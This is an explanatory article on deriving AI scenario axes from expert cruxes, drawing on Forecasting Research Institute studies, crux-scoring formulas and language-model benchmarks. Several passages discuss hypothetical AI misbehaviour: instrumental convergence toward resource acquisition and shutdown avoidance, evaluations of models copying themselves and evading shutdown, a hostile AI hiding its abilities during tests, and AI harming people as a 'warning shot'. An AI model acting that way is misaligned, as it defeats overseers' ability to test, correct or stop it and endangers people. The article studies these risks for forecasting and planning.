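# Deriving AI Scenario Axes from Expert Cruxes and Disagreement Maps

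## Scenario axes, cruxes and the case for linking them

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast with confidence. Planners write several contrasting accounts of how the world might develop, then ask how a policy or an investment would fare in each. Governments, think tanks and companies now do this for artificial intelligence, where informed people hold very different expectations. Planners could describe a practically unlimited number of futures, but a busy minister or executive will read about four or five, so someone has to decide how those few will differ. Usually invited participants decide this in an afternoon workshop. A more laborious alternative is to ask AI experts what they disagree about, work out which disagreements would change their forecasts and somebody's decision, and build the scenarios on those.

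### Axes and the two-by-two matrix

A scenario axis is a dimension, such as the speed of AI progress, along which planners vary their scenarios. Each end, or pole, is an extreme but still plausible outcome by the date in question. Two axes give four combinations of poles. Planners draw these as a two-by-two matrix and write one scenario for each quadrant.

For example, the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses two axes, the pace of AI advancement up to 2030 and how well workers' skills suit an economy where AI is widespread.

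| | Limited workforce readiness | Widespread workforce readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | The Age of Displacement | Supercharged Progress |
| Incremental AI advancement | Stalled Progress | Co-Pilot Economy |

The axes steer what readers think about. A company that reads these four stories will think about training, since workers' skills separate the left-hand column from the right. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), also uses the speed of AI progress as an axis but pairs it with the concentration of development, so its readers will think about who controls the most advanced systems. A government with money for only one programme might choose a different one depending on which set it read, and a matrix doesn't show which second axis was the better choice.

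Planners can use more axes, but each added axis with two poles doubles the number of combinations, so *n* axes give 2ⁿ. The UK Government Office for Science used five axes for its first AI scenarios in 2023, which gave 32 combinations. According to its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the team removed the implausible and incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for a final five. The 2026 edition has six axes: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. These give 64 combinations of extremes, and the office again wrote five scenarios.

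### How a workshop picks its axes

According to *The current state of scenario development* (2007), Pierre Wack created the matrix approach at Royal Dutch Shell in the 1970s, books by Peter Schwartz (1991) and Kees van der Heijden (1996) popularised it, and consultants came to treat it as the default for all their scenario work. The Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024) gives civil servants step-by-step instructions for a version of it.

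1. The group agrees on a scoping question, which sets the subject and the time horizon.
2. Participants list driving forces, meaning the trends and pressures that could shape the subject. They work through a checklist of political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces so as not to leave gaps.
3. They place each force on a grid according to how important it is for the policy area and how certain its outcome is. Some planners use numbers here: in the Center for Scenario Planning's *Impact/Uncertainty Grid*, each factor gets a rating from one to ten on both scales.
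4. They take the forces that are both important and uncertain, known as critical uncertainties, and rewrite each as a line between two opposite outcomes. "Productivity" becomes a line from high and steady growth to low and fluctuating growth.
5. They choose the top two lines as the axes.

In the facilitators' worksheet that accompanies the toolkit, the Government Office for Science's *Scenarios* (2024), participants sort at least ten critical uncertainties into two categories, such as technological and social, and choose the most significant axis in each by dot vote. The sorting helps to keep the axes independent. If one followed from the other, two of the four quadrants would describe worlds that could hardly exist. The worksheet allows 45 to 60 minutes for the whole exercise, including the rewriting.

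The procedure needs few resources and beginners can follow it, but it may not pick good axes, partly because the two words on the grid are ambiguous. A participant who rates AI-driven unemployment as "important" may mean that it would affect many other developments, or that the department would have to act differently. "Uncertain" may mean that the participant does not know what will happen, or that the people around the table disagree.

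### What a crux is

Double crux, a technique for two people stuck in an argument, provides a vocabulary for separating these meanings. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American non-profit that runs workshops on reasoning, published its first full account of the technique in 2016. Suppose two people disagree about a statement A, for instance that middle-school students should wear uniforms. They look for a statement B that they also disagree about and that both their views of A depend on. B might be that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. B is a crux for both people if the supporter would give up on uniforms on learning that B is false, and the opponent would accept them on learning that B is true. They can then look for evidence about B instead of trading arguments about A.

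In *Double Crux*, the chapter on the technique in CFAR's handbook, Duncan Sabien notes that "crux" and "crucial" share a root. He also allows for disagreements of degree, as when one person thinks a statement 60 per cent likely and another 90 per cent. The method came out of teaching practice, and Sabien acknowledged that it had not yet been formally studied. CFAR also concedes that a belief may have no single crux, for example when it rests on eight considerations and any five would be enough.

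The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, applied the idea to AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. They asked the participants for short-term indicators, most of which would be settled by 2030, that would most change their estimates of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. A crux in this sense is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger, usually distant question, called the ultimate question and written U. A shift in probability is enough, and a crux for one person can be irrelevant to another.

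### Disputed, informative, decisive

Using cruxes, a planner can separate three properties of a question that the workshop rating mixes together: whether experts dispute the answer, whether the answer would change their forecast of U, and whether it would change what someone should do. A question can have any one of these properties without the others, as an invented case shows.

Suppose a ministry must decide this year whether to build its own laboratory for testing advanced AI models or buy tests from private firms. It worries about a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Its advisers have worked out that the laboratory is the better choice whenever the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 per cent, provided the ministry can staff it.

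The advisers constantly argue about whether language models really understand what they write. This disagreement isn't a crux, because they agree about what the models can do and would give the same forecast and advice whichever side turned out to be right.

Every adviser gives even odds that AI systems will carry out whole AI research projects without human help by the end of 2028, so they do not disagree on this question. Each adviser's forecast of catastrophe would rise from 10 per cent to 16 if this happened and fall to 4 if it did not. Both 16 and 4 per cent are well above 1 per cent, so the ministry would build its laboratory either way.

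The advisers again agree on even odds that the ministry can hire enough security-cleared engineers on civil-service pay. Finding out whether it can would not change their estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe, but if it can't, the ministry would turn to the private firms.

Real participants supply similar cases. Rosenberg and colleagues found that some commonly discussed topics, such as AI's near-term economic effects, did not seem to be strong cruxes for existential catastrophe. One of their sceptics wrote that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying should call for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance, so even a large change in that person's forecast would not change the policy they recommended. In *Conditional Trees*, a companion project, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) observed that popular questions on forecasting websites are often important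 more in themselves than as indicators of other events. A workshop participant could reasonably rate such a question nine out of ten for importance.

Scenario work can lose track of the decision just as easily. The World Economic Forum offers businesses nine "no-regret" strategies that suit any of its four scenarios, such as investing in data governance. These may well be good advice, but because they suit every scenario, they give no evidence that a company's choices depend on the two axes.

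### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

In *Scenarios Emergent!*, a talk on choosing scenarios, RAND researcher Robert Lempert (2017) defined deep uncertainty as the condition in which the parties to a decision "do not know or do not agree" how likely the alternative futures are, or how actions lead to consequences. Not knowing and not agreeing often occur together, but either can occur without the other.

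Take two pairs of experts. In one pair, both experts give an event a 50 per cent chance. In the other, one expert says 5 per cent and the other says 95. The average is 50 per cent in both pairs, and a planner who saw only the average could not tell them apart. A standard identity separates the two conditions. Write *pᵢ* for the probability that expert *i* gives and *p̄* for the average. Then

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*

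The left side measures the uncertainty in the pooled forecast. On the right, the average measures the experts' own uncertainty, and the variance measures their disagreement. For the pair who both say 50 per cent, the equation gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, so all of the uncertainty is shared. For the pair at 5 and 95 per cent, it gives 0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025, so about four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from disagreement.

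This is a problem for one-to-ten ratings of uncertainty. The experts at 5 and 95 per cent are each nearly sure, so both will give the question a low uncertainty score. The average will be low and the question will drop off the list, even though the two experts disagree almost completely. A facilitator who listened to them argue would rate the same question as highly uncertain.

Questions that experts disagree about are particularly good candidates for axes. Experts who are all uncertain about a question will find scenarios at both ends possible, but if they disagree, one camp will find half the scenarios far-fetched. People who have ruled out one end of an axis probably have the most to gain from reading about it. An axis is wasted on a question if experts agree on the answer and have little doubt about it. For example, the concerned and sceptical groups that Rosenberg and colleagues studied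 gave median chances of 88 and 90 per cent, respectively, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in nearly all economically relevant domains by 2100. An axis on whether such AI arrives this century would have done little to separate the two groups.

However, a rule that admits only disputed questions can exclude ones that matter. Experts can agree that they have no idea of the answer to a question, and a decision may depend on that answer. The rule would exclude the ministry's staffing problem for this reason.

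### The proposal, and what planners must fix first

The proposal is to use as axes the questions that experts dispute and whose answers would change both forecasts of U and a decision. Planners then build scenarios from those questions, which reverses the order of an earlier approach. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Issue Decomposition* recounts that Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock advocated starting with imagined futures and writing clusters of forecasting questions that give early signs of which one is on its way.

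In rough outline, planners first fix the decision and the ultimate question, then collect candidate cruxes from experts. They score each crux by how much they expect its answer to change forecasts, and check whether the ranking holds with different experts. They separate the cruxes that events will settle within a few years from differences of worldview that no early event will settle. They draw the remaining questions as an influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which factors affect others, to avoid counting one dispute several times under different names. Where a quantitative model exists, they vary its inputs to see which ones drive the results. They also search many simulated futures for the conditions under which a policy fails. The university lecture *Scenario discovery* (2025) presents this technique as a way to find decision-relevant scenarios instead of specifying them in advance.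 Finally, they merge the remaining questions into a few axes and compare these with the axes a workshop would have chosen.

The decision and the outcome have to be chosen before the interviews begin. Experts can dispute a question on its own, but its answer can only change a particular forecast or decision. The number of office jobs lost by 2030 matters a great deal to a forecast of unemployment in 2035 but may matter very little to a forecast of human extinction. If an interviewer asks twenty experts for "the cruxes about AI", each will assume their own outcome without saying so, and their answers will not be comparable. McCaslin and colleagues avoided this by asking each of their 24 interviewees for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, defined as a world population below 5,000, before asking what would shift it.

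The amount of disagreement a planner finds can also depend on the outcome chosen. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the groups' final median forecasts for existential catastrophe by 2100 were 20 and 0.12 per cent. The same groups gave medians of 40 and 30 per cent for a broader set of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years.

Planners need to define the decision just as precisely, by specifying who is choosing, among which options, and by when. Lempert's own method, which tests strategies against many simulated futures, starts with this framing. He listed scenarios "disconnected from decisions" among the failings of sets that experts choose by judgement. The Government Office for Science designed its AI scenarios for use in all policy areas, which is sensible for a shared baseline. But its six axes aren't tied to a single decision, so a department has to supply its own before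 anyone can test whether different outcomes on those axes would change it.

Fixing the outcome and a short list of options early narrows the exercise and risks missing relevant changes. The Government Office for Science advises planners to define their scope quite widely, because a project on the future of the car, for example, is likely to miss changes in how people travel. Lempert's method partly addresses this risk, since analysts add new strategies and futures after each round and then run the test again.

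## Collecting cruxes from experts

Once planners have fixed the decision and the ultimate question, they can collect candidate cruxes by asking experts what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) tried this in two ways. In its conditional trees study, from May 2022 to October 2023, researchers interviewed people one at a time. In its adversarial collaboration, in April and May 2023, people who disagreed about AI risk worked together for eight weeks. FRI published enough detail for a planning team to copy both methods, and also described what went badly.

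### One expert at a time

A conditional tree is a diagram of events leading up to the ultimate question, showing how much each event would raise or lower the forecast. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, which uses made-up medical numbers, learning that someone is vaccinated halves the estimated chance that they are infected, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies it by 3.5. Interviewees understood the idea in about ten minutes.

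The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, who are generalist forecasters with an outstanding record on short-range questions. Each interview lasted about an hour and went roughly like this:

1. Introduction (5 minutes). The interviewer explains conditional trees with a picture and promises confidentiality. Any worked example should come from an unrelated subject, so that it doesn't plant ideas.
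2. Starting forecast (5 to 10 minutes). The expert gives a probability for the ultimate question and names the main forces behind it. The interviewer presses for a single number but says that it can be rough. "Very likely, if we do nothing" won't do, because it is already a conditional forecast.
3. First event (15 to 20 minutes). The expert brainstorms events that could happen by the first date, are at least 10 per cent likely, and would raise the forecast a lot. The interviewer reads the list back. The expert picks the best event, or joins several with "and" or "or", adds detail, and gives a new forecast for the case where it happens.
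4. Second and third events (10 to 15 minutes each). They repeat this for two later dates, usually following one path of growing danger. Experts who start with a very high forecast can look for reassuring events instead.
5. Wrap-up (5 minutes). The expert says who has influenced their views and whom they disagree with but respect, which may suggest other people to interview.

The interviewers later wished they had also asked how likely each event was, and their published script now includes the question. They advise leaving silences unfilled and completing notes within an hour of each interview. Several experts said that moving from date to date made them think differently about the subject. A few interviewees, mostly older professors, wouldn't keep to the format, and their answers were hard or impossible to turn into questions.

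### Opponents working together

For the collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues first asked the sceptics to read a series of essays on advanced AI by Holden Karnofsky and some related material. The two groups, of 11 people each, then debated on a private online forum, where moderators opened threads on the main disagreements and stepped in when an exchange turned combative. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the pair summarised each other's views before trying to think of cruxes. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls.

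Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. Every fortnight the staff chose about 11 of the most promising, quickly turned them into questions, and asked everyone to spend ten minutes forecasting each, for 33 questions in all. The staff wrote up four of the best ideas more rigorously and asked for forecasts with reasons, which took about an hour. Participants knew in advance how the staff would score their ideas.

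An expert interviewed alone can say what would change their own mind but may not know whether it would change an opponent's. In the collaboration, both camps forecast every question, so the staff learned within weeks whether what would sway one camp would also sway the other. Planners who don't have eight weeks could interview people from both camps and then send everyone the same short list of questions.

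### Wording, dates and pay

The ultimate question needs careful wording. McCaslin and colleagues defined extinction and counted AI as the cause if the deaths would have been extremely unlikely without its substantial involvement in the preceding year. Rosenberg and colleagues used the wider term "existential catastrophe", which also covers a collapse in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

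When Rosenberg and colleagues asked instead about AI killing more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median forecast was 1 per cent, roughly ten times their figure for existential catastrophe. The definition probably also affects which cruxes people suggest. Many sceptics argued that it is very hard to kill every human, and one of their strongest cruxes was whether a technology that could cause human extinction would exist by 2100. A ministry that worries about much smaller disasters shouldn't borrow either definition, because it would then collect cruxes about whether anyone could survive.

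For the intermediate dates, the interviewers began with 2030, 2050 and 2070, taken from an earlier FRI forecasting tournament. These dates did not suit experts who expected very powerful AI soon, so some early interviews produced less useful material. The interviewers then let people choose their own dates, but this makes answers harder to compare, because whether an event happens by 2035 and whether it happens by 2050 are different questions. McCaslin and colleagues recommend finding out the field's usual timescale beforehand and setting dates person by person only if there is little consensus. The collaboration avoided the problem by setting almost all its cruxes at 2030. Scenario planners also have to consider when their decision is due, since an event in 2050 can't inform a choice in 2030.

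The two studies paid people differently. The interview study offered $1,000 to any expert whose interview led to one of the "highest value" questions, though there was no time to explain how value would be measured. The prize may have encouraged experts to look for informative events, but winning also depended on how well the staff wrote up their ideas. The study had no comparison group without a prize, so nobody knows whether the prize helped. The collaboration paid by the hour, for up to ten hours a week, which makes more sense for a long debate. Experts were willing to be interviewed but much less keen to forecast the finished questions afterwards, even for a fixed fee. Planners with a limited budget might do better to spend it on forecasting.

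### From an idea to a resolvable question

In the trees study, staff rather than experts wrote the resolution criteria, the rules that settle whether an event has happened. Few of the experts had practice at this, and writing the criteria would have used up the interview. A staff member drafted several versions from the interview notes, colleagues commented, and the interviewer had the final say. They compared the drafts on how much of the expert's idea each captured, how it might wrongly resolve as "yes" or "no", how easily someone could check the answer, and how much effort forecasters would need. Specialists also find writing criteria difficult. According to FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, the forecasting platform Metaculus annuls roughly 8 per cent of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

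A question can be checkable and still fail to capture the expert's idea. One expert interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues proposed that AI systems would be helping to develop AI systems, and gave academic review articles as an example of what they might be able to write. The finished question required two of three things: three published review articles written solely by AI, three commercial apps written solely by AI, or a survey in which leading mechanical engineers said they could not do their research without AI. All three could happen without AI contributing to AI development.

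The instrumental convergence hypothesis shows the difficulty more fully. It holds that intelligent agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same sub-goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Both groups in Rosenberg and colleagues' collaboration considered the hypothesis important to the risk from AI, and the staff wrote two ten-minute questions about it.

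The first asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different domains independently showing such sub-goals. The second asked whether, in a hypothetical poll of 100 evolutionary biologists, complex-systems researchers, neuroscientists and anthropologists, at least 40 per cent would agree that most sufficiently intelligent agents would pursue goals such as self-preservation, potentially without limit. Both questions scored zero for the median member of each group, so at least half of each group expected to learn nothing from the answer.

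Participants' comments on the first question help explain why. One concerned participant thought the behaviour was easy to demonstrate. A sceptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to show it and expected more such papers. Another concerned participant said the forecast was essentially meaningless because so much depended on who judged a "demonstration". The original idea was about what powerful AI systems would do in the world, but the question was about what journals would publish by 2030. The poll was even further from the original idea, since it asked for the opinions of people in other fields.

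Two other questions were closer to the groups' concerns. One was whether developers would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million after it showed power-seeking behaviour. The other was whether ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off.

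| Question, to be settled by 2030 | Chance of "yes": concerned / sceptics | Concerned group's forecast of catastrophe after "yes" / "no" | Sceptics' forecast of catastrophe after "yes" / "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four peer-reviewed examples | 65% / 14% | 21% / 21% | 0.15% / 0.10% |
| Poll of other fields | 50% / 30% | 21% / 21% | 0.13% / 0.11% |
| Developers try to shut down a power-seeking system | 30% / 5% | 30% / 18% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
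| Evaluators find dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |

These are group medians, which can hide changes in individual forecasts. The question about evaluators was among the concerned group's strongest cruxes, even though its two medians are close together. It also suited the sceptics, who generally distrusted theoretical arguments but said real demonstrations would shift their views.

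Even these questions lose part of the idea. Instrumental convergence concerns what AI systems will tend to do, but the evaluators' question covers only what they can do. A model might be able to do everything in that question when instructed, yet never try any of it unprompted. The shutdown question does concern the tendency, but its answer also depends on the developer, because a company could produce a "no" by quietly retraining its model. Planners who turn such a crux into a scenario axis should define the axis by the original idea and use the resolvable question as one measurement of it.

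### What "if it happens" means

To find out whether an event is a crux, researchers need a conditional forecast, meaning the probability of the ultimate question U if the event C happens. They can then work out the forecast for the case where it doesn't:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] ÷ [1 − P(C)]

Rosenberg and colleagues use an invented forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 35 per cent chance that AI will show a certain dangerous behaviour by 2030. If it does, her forecast of catastrophe rises to 28 per cent. If it does not, her forecast must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7 per cent. If she had said 60 per cent instead of 28, the chance of both the behaviour and a catastrophe would be 21 per cent, which contradicts her 20 per cent chance of catastrophe overall. McCaslin and colleagues found that forecasters often contradicted themselves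 like this at first, so their survey checked each answer and prompted forecasters to revise.

A consistent answer can still be ambiguous. If the United States passes strict AI regulations, they may reduce the risk, but their passage may also be a sign that AI has become alarming enough to force Congress to act. So a forecaster could be more worried after hearing the news without thinking that the regulations do harm. Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most of their participants answered in this way, treating each event as evidence about the kind of world they would be living in. Readers therefore cannot tell from the forecasts whether people thought an event would be good or bad in itself.

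On the Effective Altruism Forum, Will Aldred raised the same problem with the trees study. The study's experts thought extinction was about twice as likely if, by 2030, AI systems had shut large numbers of people out of things like their bank accounts or elections. Aldred pointed out that such a "warning shot" might also reduce the risk by frightening governments into action. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question, and that this kind of event might not provoke much of a reaction. It added that the concerned group in the collaboration would lower its forecast after a different kind of warning, in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people.

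The direction of that second effect reversed between the two versions of the question. In the ten-minute version, the concerned group's median forecast was 37 per cent if the killings happened and 23 per cent if they did not. In the hour-long version, it was 17 per cent if they happened and 23 per cent if they did not. The rewording, the extra time to think, or the small number of people may explain the change.

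People may also imagine different things when they read the same question. McCaslin and colleagues asked about a world in which, by 2070, no AI system was both highly capable and shown to be aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its developers intend. The experts' forecasts of extinction rose by half on average, while the superforecasters' fell by a fifth. The researchers suggest that the superforecasters may have pictured a world without highly capable AI.

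Planners can reduce the confusion by asking experts two versions of the question. Planners choosing signposts need to know the event's value as evidence, so they can begin with "Suppose you learn in 2030 that the law has passed." A minister deciding whether to support the law needs to know its own effect, and "Suppose the law passes because of an unrelated political bargain" comes closer to measuring that.

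### Events nobody expects, and hours nobody has

Experts asked for events that would change their forecasts tended to propose dramatic and unlikely ones, despite the 10 per cent minimum. The killings in the collaboration are an extreme case. Sceptics said these would raise their forecast about tenfold, but gave them only about a 0.2 per cent chance by 2030, so they expected to learn almost nothing. FRI's question writers sometimes removed conditions to make an event more likely, which works up to a point, but a milder event also tends to be less alarming. McCaslin and colleagues also wonder whether the minimum should be higher than 10 per cent, partly because experts sometimes rate dangers in their own field as more likely than superforecasters do. Planners can keep the most dramatic events on a separate list, as Rosenberg and colleagues did with their "red flags".

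The bigger obstacle is labour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the collaboration, and the median concerned participant spent 31. If those figures are typical, the 22 participants worked about 1,200 hours in total, excluding staff time. For the trees study, staff held 24 interviews and dealt with 75 questions. McCaslin and colleagues now suggest asking for fewer events and writing up only one or two questions per interview.

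Filtering the questions quickly is less promising. In the trees study, eight superforecasters first spent about a minute on each question, and the staff used the results to help choose 13 questions for forecasts that took about 20 minutes each. For the 2030 questions, the quick and slow scores were almost uncorrelated (0.03). A question about whether revenue from deep learning would keep doubling every two years scored zero with every respondent in the quick round but ranked second among the 2030 questions in the slow round. The two rounds agreed closely on questions for later dates, but a planner could not have known that in advance.

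### Using language models

Language models could take over some of this work, as McCaslin and colleagues suggested in 2024. Models can already write checkable questions in bulk. FutureSearch used them to produce and resolve 1,499 hard questions about news, business and technology from the last three months of 2025. This does not show whether models can write informative questions.

*CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026), co-written by FRI researchers, tested how well language models propose cruxes. It gave eight models the same recent news articles and 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, a model had to propose one crux that events would settle within a particular 30-day period. The researchers then measured, in bits of information, how far the market's forecast moved between the day before the crux was settled and the day after. Claude Opus 4.6, the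 best of the eight, averaged 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a moment picked at random and 0.129 for the best moment picked with hindsight. Only three models did significantly better than random.

Models' scores rose steeply with their general capability, so newer models will probably do better. When the researchers told other models how Claude Opus's cruxes had turned out, those models forecast the original questions more accurately. But market prices also move for unrelated reasons, and a 30-day test is weak evidence about cruxes for an outcome in 2100.

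In the same experiment, a small difference in wording greatly changed how informative a crux was. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus proposed asking whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, while DeepSeek-V3.1's question required an arrest and charges. The market moved sharply when police arrested two suspects. By the time prosecutors brought charges four days later, traders had already taken most of the news into account. Claude's crux captured 0.135 bits and DeepSeek's captured 0.002. Since models can write dozens of variants with little effort, they may be useful for trying out different thresholds before experts see a question.

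A planner might also ask a model for the cruxes behind its own forecast. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, found that this works badly. They had models forecast 59 basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions many times, and looked for factual points on which the forecasts disagreed. They then grouped these cruxes with similar ones that a model had named beforehand, and measured the share of groups that contained cruxes from both sources. The overlap was 13 per cent for the basketball games and 40 per cent for the Metaculus questions, whereas shuffling the labels at random would have given 39 and 71 per cent. Extracting cruxes from a single finished forecast came closer but still missed many of those found by comparing several.

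The main forecasts came from small models, and the researchers counted every crux equally, so the cruxes a model failed to predict may not have mattered much. Still, a planner who uses a model this way should have it repeat the forecast and compare the reasoning. FRI's experts also had to predict what would change their minds, and nobody yet knows how well they did. McCaslin and colleagues propose asking their participants for new forecasts once the questions start to resolve in 2030.

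Models may be more dependable as assistants in a debate between people. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues used them this way in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), which covers a dispute between psychologists about why people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The models extracted each side's claims, helped to find the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the researchers refined and ran. Afterwards the two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses moved closer together. The study had no comparison without AI, so it does not measure how much work the models saved. The psychologists could also settle their argument with an experiment, which people who disagree about AI in 2100 cannot do.

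## Scoring cruxes by how much they would change beliefs

Interviews and debates leave planners with a long list of questions and several people's forecasts for each. Planners need a way to score the questions to find the few that matter. Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores. Value of information (VOI) is how much a person expects the answer to a crux to change their forecast of the ultimate question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people's disagreement should shrink or grow once they know the answer.

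### Value of information

An event that would transform someone's forecast makes a poor crux if it will almost certainly never happen. So does a likely event that would leave the forecast where it was. VOI therefore weights the size of each change by its probability. For a crux C and an ultimate question U,

VOI = P(C) · D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) · D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new forecast *p* and an old forecast *q*:

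D(*p*, *q*) = *p* · log₁₀(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) · log₁₀((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Statisticians call D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is based on the logarithmic score, in which a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. If *p* is the right probability, D is how much a forecaster can expect their score to improve by switching from *q* to *p*. It is zero when the two forecasts are the same.

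Alice, the invented forecaster, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent. She gave the crux a 35 per cent chance of happening, and forecast a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe if it happened and 15.7 per cent if it did not.

D(0.28, 0.20) = 0.00797

D(0.157, 0.20) = 0.00267

VOI = 0.35 × 0.00797 + 0.65 × 0.00267 = 0.0045

This number means little until Alice compares it with the best score available. The most informative question possible would simply tell her whether the catastrophe will happen, taking her forecast to 100 per cent or to zero. The VOI of that question is the entropy of U, a standard measure of uncertainty:

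maximum VOI = −[P(U) · log₁₀ P(U) + P(not U) · log₁₀ P(not U)]

For a forecast of 20 per cent the maximum is 0.217, so Alice's crux, which could move her forecast to either 28 or 15.7 per cent, scores only 2.08 per cent of maximum (POM). That is about as high as the concerned group's best questions for 2030. Individuals' own best questions scored somewhat higher, with a median POM of 5.3 per cent in the concerned group and 9.5 per cent among the sceptics. A crux would score about 5 per cent if it had a one-in-five chance of lowering someone's forecast from 25 per cent to about 6 per cent.

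*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the same formula the mutual information between U and C, which is zero if the two are independent. The post also excludes any crux whose resolution criteria overlap with those of U, and planners should do the same. For example, a question about whether AI will kill 99 per cent of humanity would score very well only because it nearly repeats the question about extinction.

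### Value of discrimination

A crux can be informative for two people without bringing them any closer together. To find out whether it would, planners first need a measure of how far apart they are now. Rosenberg and colleagues apply D to the two forecasts of U, *a* and *b*, in both directions:

disagreement = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*)

VOD is two people's present disagreement minus the disagreement they can expect after learning the answer to the crux. Calculating the latter requires a single probability for the crux, but the two people usually give different ones. The researchers convert both to odds and take the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product.

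In their example, another invented Alice disagrees with Bob about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI | 99% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 60% | 0.4% |

Their present disagreement is 1.28. If AGI arrives, both will say 60 per cent and the disagreement will be zero. If it does not, Bob will move slightly further from Alice and the disagreement will be 1.53. Odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 have a geometric mean of 1, or a 50 per cent chance, so

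VOD = 1.28 − (0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1.53) = 0.52

A perfect crux would remove the whole disagreement, so the maximum VOD here is 1.28, and this crux's VOD is about 40 per cent of that. Since its VOD is positive, it is a convergent crux. A divergent crux has a negative VOD, which means the two people should expect to disagree more once they know the answer.

Under this formula, VOD can't be positive if two people give consistent forecasts and agree on the chance of the crux. Each person's possible new forecasts must average out to their present one, and this measure of disagreement rises faster and faster as forecasts move apart. Any convergence under one answer is therefore at least offset by divergence under the other. This means a convergent crux is always a question to which the two people assign different probabilities. The ministry's advisers all gave even odds that AI would carry out whole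 research projects by 2028, so they could learn a great deal from the answer but should not expect it to reduce their disagreement.

### What scored well

Rosenberg and colleagues calculated VOI for each participant, and VOD for each of the 121 pairings of a concerned participant with a sceptic. The table gives medians for some of the questions, as percentages of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | VOI, concerned | VOI, sceptics | VOD, pairs |
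|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| Superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters expect a technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
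| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.09% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before release | 0.00% | 0.00% | −0.03% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecasts of catastrophe | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

The METR question was the best convergent crux. Counting both the ten-minute and the hour-long versions, it was the strongest for 49 of the 121 pairs, while the next best question was strongest for only seven. The groups' median chances of a "yes", 25 and 1 per cent, combine to about 5.5 per cent, so the score depends mainly on what happens if evaluators find nothing. In that case the concerned group would become a little less worried and the sceptics would stay close to zero, so the groups would not meet in the middle.

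One concerned participant did not fit this pattern and would cut their forecast from 60 to 3 per cent if evaluators found the abilities. This participant reasoned that a capable AI with hostile aims would be foolish to reveal such abilities in a test, so an AI that revealed them would probably be aligned.

The alignment researchers question was the most divergent. In the pair with the median score, a concerned participant with the alias Riley put the chance of catastrophe at 30 per cent, and a sceptic called Claire put it at 0.0000001 per cent. Riley gave a 20 per cent chance that the researchers would become much less worried. Riley's forecast of catastrophe would fall to 15 per cent if they did and rise to 33.75 per cent if they did not. Claire gave a 1 per cent chance that they would become much less worried, and her forecast would not change either way. Combining their odds gives a 4.8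 per cent chance, so Riley would probably become more worried while Claire's forecast stayed the same. Their disagreement would grow from 2.59 to an expected 2.86, which gives the score of −10.33 per cent. If the calculation used Riley's 20 per cent, the disagreement would grow by only 0.3 per cent, so nearly all of the divergence comes from Claire's doubt that the researchers will change their minds.

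For both groups, the most informative question for 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants saw such a change as a sign that something important had happened. That is reasonable, but planners can't use the question as an axis because a scenario has to specify what happened. Planners could ask the participants what they imagined would have persuaded those people.

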